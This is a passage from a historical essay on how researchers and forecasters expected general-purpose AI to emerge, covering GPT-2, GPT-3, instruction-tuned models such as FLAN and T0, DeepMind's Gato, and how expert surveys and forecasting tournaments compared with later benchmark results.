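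Training one network on several games was harder. Tasks that share a network adjust the same weights, and an adjustment that helps with one task can undo what the network learned for another. Teh and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reported that this interference could make joint training unstable and sometimes slower than training on each task alone. A task with large rewards could also dominate the rest. Drexler's argument depended on this kind of negative transfer.

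The same researchers, however, proposed a remedy called Distral. It gave each task its own learner and added a shared model of the behaviour the learners had in common, which in turn guided all of them. Distral produced useful transfer between tasks in three-dimensional game environments. This is evidence for both sides, since learning one task did help with others, but the researchers got that benefit by keeping separate learners. Drexler mentioned another remedy. Researchers training one agent on several Atari games could not just add up the scores, because a point in one game has no fixed value in another, so they had to keep adjusting the rewards during training. At least some of the interference therefore came from how rewards were scaled, which better methods could reduce, and did not prove that the skills conflicted.

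The results were more encouraging for networks that learned from labelled examples. In *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017), Kaiser and colleagues trained a single network on eight tasks: classifying photographs, captioning images, recognising speech, analysing the grammar of sentences, and translating in four directions between English and German or French. Joint training considerably improved performance on tasks with little data and reduced it only slightly, if at all, on tasks with plenty. Grammatical analysis improved even when the only other task was classifying photographs. Photographs have no obvious connection to syntax, so the gain may have come from some general benefit of extra training. The network still performed worse than the best specialised systems of the time.

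McCann and colleagues at Salesforce tried something similar with language alone in 2018. Their test, decaNLP, turned ten tasks into questions about a piece of text. The network might receive a sentence and a question asking for it in German, or a film review and a question asking whether it was positive. This let one network attempt all ten tasks without a separate part for each. It did somewhat worse on most of them than copies trained on a single task. But it was better at picking out kinds of facts it had not met in training, and its training also helped it learn some new tasks.

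A company that wanted the best possible translator in 2018 would still have trained a specialised translation system, as Drexler expected. But both papers appeared before his report, and they weaken the inference from games to other tasks. Interference between games was poor evidence about tasks that share a language, and in Kaiser's experiment joint training helped most on tasks with few examples. Ngo later said that building a separate system for each job was likely to fail for such tasks.

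### The search for generality in games

Many people who expected a general learner thought it would come from reinforcement learning rather than from work on translation or grammar, which is why Drexler gave reinforcement learning a section of his report. Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence in terms of observations, actions and rewards, the same terms researchers use to describe a reinforcement learning task. Legg later co-founded DeepMind. The method also needed only a score, not labelled answers, so in principle it could apply to anything from playing a video game to running a business. Results on Atari games and Go had shown how well it could work on one task at a time, and the natural next step was to increase the number of tasks.

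In December 2016 OpenAI, a laboratory founded the year before, released Universe, a software platform in which an agent used a computer as a person does. The agent saw the pixels on the screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so the same agent could in principle attempt any program. The first release had more than a thousand environments, including browser games and simple tasks on web pages. OpenAI hoped to develop a single agent that could use its experience in some of these environments to master difficult new ones quickly, and said this would be a major step towards general intelligence.

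The idea was reasonable if, as Ngo later suggested, memorised rules of thumb are not enough when environments vary. But an agent that began with no knowledge had to learn almost everything by trial and error, including what a button was for. On a web page where a person could read the instructions, the agent might press keys for a very long time before earning its first reward by chance.

Universe never produced the agent OpenAI had hoped for. In February 2019, weeks after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned by predicting text from web pages.

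## 2018 to 2022: Models that performed tasks they were not trained for

By 2018, researchers working on language had found a way to reuse one network's learning for many tasks. They pretrained the network once, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, usually on thousands of labelled examples or more. This made specialised systems much easier to build, but each task still needed its own system and its own examples, which are hard to collect for a task like criticising a short story.

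*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) introduced GPT-2 to test what a model could learn from pretraining alone. The paper described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". The two most ambitious attempts to train one model on many tasks, including decaNLP, had used 10 and 17 tasks. Networks usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well within a task, so they might need as many tasks to generalise across tasks. Researchers could hardly build thousands of datasets by hand, but web pages already contained many examples of people translating, summarising and answering questions.

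### Why predicting the next word can teach other tasks

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Measured in bits, the error is about 10 if that probability was one in a thousand, and 2 if it was one in four. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error over billions of pieces.

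Some passages are hard to predict without a particular skill. One page in GPT-2's training text quoted a French saying that begins "Mentez mentez" and continued with "which translates as". A model that has learned some French can give "Lie" a much higher probability as the next word than a model that has learned only English grammar. A model also predicts the answers on a quiz page more accurately if it has stored them, and the number after "48 plus 76 is" more accurately if it can add. Web users often write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a summary, and predicting the summary requires some grasp of the preceding text.

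Partial skill also reduces a model's errors, so training can improve a skill a little at a time. For example, a model that has learned only that a sum is a number, and usually a slightly longer one than the numbers added, will make smaller errors than one that might predict any word.

Radford and colleagues also put the argument more formally. A specialised translator learns the probability of an output given an input. A system with many tasks needs the probability of an output given both an input and a task. Ordinary language can express all three as one sequence, such as an instruction followed by an English text and its French translation. A language model that learns to predict the whole sequence also learns to predict the translation at the end, and one that predicted such sequences as well as possible would also do the task as well as possible. Because everything is text, nobody has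 to choose separate inputs, outputs and measures of success for each task. Drexler had counted that choice among the difficulties of training one system on very different tasks.

The argument doesn't guarantee that real training gets close to this ideal. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models could learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labelled examples. Translations are a tiny share of web text, so learning to translate French barely changes the average error, and a small network lowers its error more by using its weights on more common patterns. Training also rewards a model only for predicting what people write, so if most pages give the wrong answer to a question, predicting that answer produces a lower error than predicting the right one.

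### GPT-2: many tasks, done badly

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It did so without the hand-entered knowledge that Lenat had expected Cyc to need before it could learn by reading.

The researchers tested GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. In one test, the model read a passage and answered a series of questions about it. It scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of how closely its answers overlapped with people's. This matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on the test's own set of more than 127,000 questions and answers. People scored 89, and the best fine-tuned system was close to that. GPT-2 also used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

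GPT-2's other results were worse. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" to a news article, the model produced something like a summary, but it scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. The score fell further without the hint, so the hint did affect the output. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up managed 30 to 50%. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, it scored 11.5 from French into English, against 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without paired translations. Even this score surprised Radford and colleagues, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the training text.

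"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, described the model's performance as "far from use-able". The results were still new evidence of breadth, because one network with one set of weights had attempted translation, factual questions and other tasks without being trained specifically for any of them. The largest of the four model sizes tested also did much better than the smallest, giving more than five times as many correct answers to the factual questions.

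### GPT-3: learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI then built the same kind of model on a much larger scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions for comparison. The researchers tested each version with three forms of in-context learning: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot).

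A short few-shot prompt for one of their tasks could look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
g.a/r d!e.n = garden
w!i n/t.e r = winter
p/l.a!n e.t =
```

The model predicts how this text continues. Each complete line has a jumbled word, an equals sign and the correct word, so the most likely continuation is "planet". The examples serve the same purpose as a fine-tuning set, but they affect only the model's output for this prompt.

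Scores depended on how many examples the prompt contained:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols from a word (% correct) | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Restoring a reversed word (% correct) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Trivia questions (% correct) | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam (% correct) | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 21 | 34 | 39 |

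GPT-3 answered most of the trivia questions without any examples, presumably because its pretraining data included the facts and the format. Examples helped much more with removing symbols, which people seldom do in writing. Every version of the model failed on reversed words. The model receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 words, so any task involving single letters is harder for it than it looks.

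Arithmetic is a better test of whether GPT-3 was only repeating its training text. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit and about a tenth of five-digit. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written in two common ways, and found only 17. Some of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than remembering.

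But GPT-3 hadn't learned the column-by-column method taught at school either. If it had, and was equally likely to make a mistake in every column, 80% on three-digit sums would imply about 69% on five-digit sums, far above its actual score. It had apparently learned something between a table of answers and a general procedure.

GPT-3 failed at some ordinary language tasks. It scored 49%, no better than chance, at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even though Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task. It also did poorly on school reading exams and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspected that reading only forwards puts a model at a disadvantage when it has to compare two passages.

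GPT-3's developers couldn't tell whether the model learned a task from the examples in its prompt or recognised one it had met in training. They thought this probably varied by task, since translation must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words was more likely to be learned from the examples. They also couldn't rule out that some test questions had been in the training text, because a bug had spoiled their attempt to remove the overlap and retraining the model would have cost too much. When they excluded every test question that might have overlapped with the training text, most scores hardly changed. Later researchers tested for memorisation in other ways.

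GPT-3 was surprising because a single network did so many tasks without task-specific training. It was not a breakthrough in skill at most individual tasks. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tests, it averaged 71.8, about the same as a far smaller 2018 network fine-tuned for the tests and well below the best fine-tuned system's 89.0. Someone who tracked only the record score on each test could have missed GPT-3 almost entirely. The AI Index (2021), an annual review of the field, described GPT-3's ability to do tasks without specific training as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That is a little unfair to GPT-2, which did attempt many tasks, but it is right about learning from examples. Across 42 tests, scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included a few examples than when it included none, so the larger versions were making better use of the examples.

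### Holding out whole families of tasks

An ordinary web page can contain the same material as a fine-tuning set. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, pointed to websites that contain only trivia questions and answers. If GPT-3 had been trained on thousands of these, its trivia score would not be evidence that it could do a task it wasn't trained for. Two teams therefore set out to train models on some families of tasks and test them on others.

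The first was at Google, where Wei, Bosma and colleagues made FLAN, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took a pretrained model with 137 billion weights and fine-tuned it on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They sorted 62 datasets into 12 families, and for each family they tested, they trained a model without that family's datasets. When they tested natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out the paraphrasing datasets because the two tasks are similar.

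FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat its own unmodified version on most datasets, which is better evidence of transfer because FLAN and GPT-3 are different pretrained models. Performance on the held-out task families generally rose as the researchers added more families to training, although adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with the same examples but no instructions, and those models did substantially worse on held-out tasks. So much of what carried over seems to have been the ability to work out from an instruction what the user wants. This is transfer by the definition used here, and it is useful because almost any task can start with an instruction. But it doesn't mean that practice at translation made the model better at logic.

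The same training also produced negative transfer, making models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had enough left to follow new instructions. The same kind of interference had troubled DeepMind's experiments with games, but here it disappeared at a larger size. Even the large model gained little from instructions when the task was to finish an incomplete sentence, which pretraining had already taught it to do. It beat its unmodified version on only three of seven such tasks.

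Webson and colleagues built T0, a model with 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. They left four kinds of task out of its training: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They chose inference partly because most people can do it without being taught. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from the held-out tasks. On all 11, it beat an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on the other tasks. This comparison was among the most direct tests of transfer run on language models at the time.

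The two teams got different results with small models. Webson and colleagues found gains even in a model with 3 billion weights, well below the size at which FLAN's method had hurt performance. They noted that their model had a different design and had first learned by filling in gaps in text, and that their instructions were more varied. Whatever the reason, the model size at which instruction training starts to help is not fixed.

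They also found that GPT-3's answers depended on the wording of the prompt. On one inference test, it got 59% right with OpenAI's own wording and was close to guessing with nine others. A paraphrase wouldn't confuse a person who understood the task. T0 had a similar weakness when choosing a passage's ending. Its typical score rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instructions.

Except for FLAN's translation tests, the held-out tasks were all in English, and most had short answers that were easy to mark. Both teams looked for test questions in the pretraining text and found no overlap that would explain the results. But the pretraining text may still have contained similar kinds of task, because people draw inferences in almost everything they write. The experiments showed transfer between families of language task, which is much narrower than generality across all human work.

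### Gato: one network for text, games and a robot arm

In May 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described Gato, a model that handled more than language, in *A Generalist Agent*. They turned text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into sequences of numbers and trained one network, with about 1.2 billion weights, to predict them. It learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. For most of the control tasks, it learned from recordings of specialised agents that DeepMind had already trained.

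Gato probably covered more different tasks than any single network published before it. Its training included those tasks, so its breadth doesn't show that it could generalise, or that learning one task, such as chatting, helped it with another, such as stacking blocks. The evidence of such transfer was limited. When the researchers fine-tuned Gato on held-out tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but gave no advantage over starting from scratch on the Atari game *Boxing*. Sceptics could fairly compare Gato to many separate programs behind one menu, although its tasks shared the same weights and interfered with each other less than the earlier game experiments would have led people to expect.

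### Who had expected this

Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, both senior researchers at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, which gave reasons to expect general-purpose models. In 2019 they and their colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would learn to perform tasks demonstrated in its training text, because doing so would help it predict the text. The one measured trend supporting this was the improvement across four sizes of GPT-2. In 2020 they added that prediction error had fallen smoothly as models grew, and that in-context learning depends on storing many skills in the weights. It was therefore plausible that in-context learning would also improve with size. Each forecast was published with the result it predicted, so the papers can't show how long in advance anyone believed it.

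Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, turned the idea into a forecast about generality in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that if researchers kept adding weights, data and computing power to a simple, uniform network, it would develop increasingly sophisticated abilities, because these are the easiest way to reduce error on varied data. A model learns spelling and common phrases first, then grammar and facts. After that, most of its remaining error is in passages that are hard to predict without reasoning. Branwen wrote the essay in response to GPT-3, so it counts as a forecast only of later models.

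The scaling hypothesis, as this view came to be called, is a claim about breadth. It implies nothing definite about dates or about which abilities will appear at which size. OpenAI's second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, while the largest got nearly all of them right. Nobody could have predicted that jump from a smooth fall in average error.

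Amodei and Sutskever, writing with Brown and colleagues, were more cautious than Branwen. They wrote that scaling up prediction alone was likely to reach its limits, and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning or training on people's judgements. Participants in a discussion summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) were more optimistic. They found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

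GPT-3 fits neither side of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky very well. It needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but people didn't have to write that content specially for a machine or connect many separate tools. Its design was simple and very general, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but his account had implied that a general system would mostly fail until all its parts were in place, whereas GPT-3 could do a broad range of tasks at a mediocre level.

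### The dispute over what GPT-3 had learned

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020 that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but very little about the world. In one of their tests, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus and Davis thought that fluent writing hid failures like this, and that a larger model of the same kind would not solve the problem.

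Their criticism of GPT-3's reliability holds up well. Brown and colleagues had themselves noticed that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and the experiment with ten wordings suggests that some of its successes depended on a lucky choice of prompt. The stronger criticism that such models can only recombine what they have read is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. GPT-3 added numbers whose sums were almost never in its training text, and T0 improved on whole families of tasks after training on other families.

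T0 and FLAN are different models from GPT-3, and both had extra training. Their results are evidence about what this kind of network can learn, but they don't show that GPT-3 understood Marcus and Davis's juice example. Marcus and Davis could have been right about GPT-3 and too pessimistic about its successors. The held-out results are weak evidence against that pessimism. FLAN's held-out tasks included a test of everyday physical reasoning, which Marcus and Davis cared about, but its extra training helped less on commonsense tasks than on tasks such as translation or question answering.

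Yudkowsky discussed the same question with Richard Ngo in the autumn of 2021, in written conversations that MIRI later published. Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" of it. Yudkowsky could not remember making any notable predictions himself about what AI could do before AGI. But he wasn't persuaded that a GPT with 300 trillion weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would be equal to a person.

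Yudkowsky described GPT-3's processing as a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". He agreed that it had been trained on more text than most people read, but he thought this breadth was worth little without depth. He thought many people in the bottom tenth of the population for intelligence could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if they were paid enough, whereas GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Ngo suggested giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that for a fair comparison the person would have to read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and learn to write another.

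Ngo had already disputed that description in September, in a written summary of his views. He argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence are two ends of a continuum. To store more patterns, a network has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds up a model of that world. GPT-3's arithmetic fits this account, since it was better than a memorised table and worse than a rule. Ngo admitted that he had arrived at the idea after the fact and had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. This weakens his argument as a prediction, but his admission is an unusually clear record of someone changing his mind about generality because of these models.

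Yudkowsky accepted part of this in his comments on the summary. He agreed that one could believe in a continuum, but thought that GPT-like designs might still stop short of human depth, just as earlier designs had learned shallow patterns but had trouble with deeper ones. He also expected some abilities to appear suddenly at thresholds, and the jump in arithmetic between the two largest versions of GPT-3 is at least compatible with that. In their later conversation, Ngo asked about a future GPT that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky answered that if its points came from the internet, it would need only a good memory and a little talent for paraphrase, and could do this without being able to do science.

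## 2016 to 2022: What surveys and tournaments predicted before ChatGPT

Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument over GPT-3 is hard to score because neither of them had to commit to a date or a test result. Between 2016 and 2022, participants in several surveys and tournaments predicted dates, probabilities and scores, and some of their answers can now be checked. Nearly all of the questions were about when machines would be able to do particular tasks, and very few were about whether the same machine would do all of them.

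### What experts expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a survey from May and June 2016 in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The averaged forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. It gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance within 122 years.

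Grace and colleagues wanted HLMI to capture what people usually mean by human-level or general AI. They adapted the definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The HLMI definition set a higher standard, but it referred to machines in the plural, so a collection of specialised systems could satisfy it.

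In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions, as they did again in 2023. Respondents who named a year gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) was much wider. The median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while respondents who considered four particular jobs before all jobs gave FAOL a 0.01% chance over the same period. The median date for automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years away, ten years later than the date for automating every task, even though those tasks presumably include AI research.

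People with a firm view about the date would not answer like this. The dates themselves deserve little weight, though a change between two identically worded surveys can still be informative.

Of the 74 respondents who described what other people misunderstood, 13 thought people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and nine thought people underestimated the distance to generality or open-ended tasks. Only two thought people overestimated the distance to strong AI.

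The American government took a similar view that October and defined general AI more clearly. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, described it as a future system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such a system would not arrive "for at least decades". In a covering letter, two of the president's advisers called broad human-level intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, but they expected machines to overtake people at more and more tasks.

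According to a footnote, the reason was that each application of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had been able to extend one solution into something generally useful. According to another, readers should not take success at one task as a sign of much broader ability.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects some of the comments on AI the White House received that year. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that Watson and AlphaGo had given people the false impression that AI systems had general, transferable intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said most experts agreed that AI worked well only in specialised domains.

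White House staff also asked researchers how the government could tell general AI was getting closer. Some suggested watching for a single system that could do a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced several, or for progress on transfer learning. None of these answers gave a date, but they addressed generality in a way the survey's questions did not.

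### How the 2016 task forecasts turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence yet. But Grace and colleagues also asked when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years.

Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The definition allows a laboratory a year to do the work, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that laboratories had publicly achieved ten of the tasks and estimated that respondents had expected about nine.

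He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability a forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if the respondents had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner. When Levermore shuffled the dates between tasks at random, the score was 0.31, so the respondents seem to have had some idea which tasks would come first. This is modest evidence of skill, since there were only 32 tasks, he shuffled the dates only once, and deciding whether a laboratory had achieved a task often took judgement.

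The forecasts were good on average, but Levermore found that progress had been faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The table gives some of the clearest cases, with respondents' median estimate of the number of years until each task had a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Task | Years to even odds, from 2016 | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the internet | 10 | Yes |
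| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 10 | Yes |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 10 | Yes |
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best people | 4 | No |
| Beat the best *StarCraft 2* players half the time, from video of the screen | 5 | No |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | No |

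The result for robotics depends mostly on the laundry task, because the forecast dates for the survey's other two robot tasks had not yet arrived. Respondents gave even odds that each of these, assembling any LEGO set and winning a five-kilometre race on two legs, would be achieved within ten years.

The Atari task also tested quick learning, because the system could have no knowledge of the particular game and very little practice. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2021, which Levermore judged too optimistic. Meanwhile, GPT-3 had begun to pick up small language tasks from a few examples in a prompt, which no item in the survey covered. The survey's items on quick learning mainly involved pictures and games, such as recognising an animal from one labelled photograph or learning an unfamiliar computer game in ten minutes.

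### MMLU, MATH and the Hypermind contest

Two sets of exam questions let forecasters make more exact predictions. MMLU, which came out in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, some from practice tests for graduate school. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, guessing gets about 25% of them right, and most models at the time did little better. GPT-3 got 44%, and an expert in each subject would get about 90%.

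MATH followed a few months later. Its problems come from US competitions for the best high-school mathematicians and are not multiple-choice. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model scored about 7%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, and the test's creators concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

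MMLU tests breadth better than MATH, which tests depth in one subject. The MMLU score is an average over many subjects, and a system that could answer only law questions would fail most of the others.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning whose group had released MATH, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any system would achieve on each of four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). For June 2022, forecasters had predicted 57% on MMLU, and the best system got 68%. On MATH they had predicted 13%, and the best system got 50%.

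Scores on MMLU rose from their 2021 level by almost twice as many points as forecast, and scores on MATH by more than seven times as many. On both tests, the forecasters had considered such high scores very unlikely. On the other two tests, progress was a little faster than expected at recognising what happens in videos, and slower than expected at classifying images altered to fool the system.

Two circumstances partly excuse the forecasters. Google announced the 50% result on MATH the day the question closed, and the forecast would have looked much better if the announcement had come a day later. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty participants could express. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would have surprised him anyway.

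Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a separate forecast, which had no such limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be lower than the one Google reported in 2022.

Researchers would probably have done no better than the contest's forecasters. When the forecasters predicted that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025, Steinhardt was surprised at how much progress they expected, and he believed he was already more optimistic than most of his colleagues. Somebody had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is anecdotal, because hardly any researchers had published forecasts. A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that results on past tests should have made everyone less confident. Scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of its publication,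 and few people had yet tried to build anything for MATH.

The MMLU record is better evidence of generality than the MATH record. It belonged to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that had only ordinary pretraining on a broad mixture of text. That single model had learned enough law, medicine, history and physics to answer about two-thirds of the questions. The MATH record belonged to Minerva, a general-purpose model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, which is a step towards building a specialised system. Minerva's score is good evidence of how quickly developers could make a language model better at mathematics, but weaker evidence of what such a model learns without special preparation. It still has some value as evidence of generality, because the extra training was on many kinds of technical writing and Minerva presumably relied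 on its broader pretraining to interpret the questions.

### The 2022 survey of researchers

Grace and colleagues repeated their survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, with 738 respondents from the same two conferences. The 50% year for HLMI was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the 2016 forecasts with those from a separate survey of 296 researchers at these conferences. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, dates that survey to 2019 and gives its 50% year as 2060.

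GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN and T0 all appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the expected date of HLMI hardly moved, and the date for FAOL moved later, from 2136 to 2164. Researchers may still have noticed general-purpose models, since someone could have expected a single system to do all kinds of office work soon and still thought that automating plumbing would take until 2060.

The forecasts for particular tasks are harder to defend. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. According to Planned Obsolescence, these models could do two things that respondents had expected to take years: write a good essay for a school history class and answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Levermore, judging between the two releases, agreed about the questions but didn't yet count the essay as achieved.

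This mistake is worse than it looks because the survey counted a task as already feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. Anything that ChatGPT or GPT-4 could do on release was therefore feasible when the researchers answered the survey, so they misjudged what was possible at the time as well as what would become possible later.

This may be partly because many machine learning researchers don't work on language and had little reason to follow language research closely. Most had probably not spent time with the best models, and published test scores gave little idea of how many things GPT-3 could do.

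### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. They included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, had to explain their forecasts, and could win prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

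One question asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so the 9% median is a single expert's answer. The question is also odd because participants had to forecast both the technology and Bostrom's opinion of it. It doesn't specify how broad a system would have to be, though Bostrom would presumably expect anything he called AGI to be very broad.

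Another tournament question was much more useful for studying generality. It asked when the first "unified" AI system would meet four conditions: pass a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across diverse fields of expertise, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The conditions resemble those of the Metaculus question about a unified system but are somewhat easier. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

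These dates are late for conditions that a system could meet while still being unable to lay a brick or run a shop. The superforecasters expected all four to be met in the same year that researchers in that summer's survey expected HLMI, which requires far greater skill. This suggests that the superforecasters thought broad ability in one system would be hard to achieve even at a fairly modest level of skill, though the two groups were different people, so the match doesn't make anyone's beliefs inconsistent. *Montezuma's Revenge* may explain some of the delay, since a language model that met the other three conditions might still play it badly. Which condition the forecasters expected to be met last can't be determined from the medians.

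The superforecasters' answers about AGI are also hard to reconcile with each other. In a survey run from November 2022 to February 2023, after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. About 26% of them put the chance at 50% or higher. But about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. That statement didn't define AGI, and many of them may have had something less demanding in mind.

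Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together on both of the main AGI questions. The AI experts moved further apart, although there were so few of them that one or two people changing their minds could explain it.

Teams that expected AGI sooner pointed to recent language models and to the possibility that larger models would keep improving. Those that expected it later thought that this improvement might stop and that breakthroughs would be necessary. This disagreement resembled the dispute over Branwen's scaling hypothesis, and the tournament had no question that would settle it directly.

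The tournament included questions about test scores, and participants again expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that superforecasters and experts assigned to the scores language models later achieved. Superforecasters gave 9% to the result on MATH, 7% to MMLU and 20% to QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The experts did better, with 21%, 25% and 44%. Superforecasters have a good record mainly on political and economic questions about a year ahead, and here subject knowledge seems to have helped more than general forecasting skill.

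### Mistakes about speed and mistakes about generality

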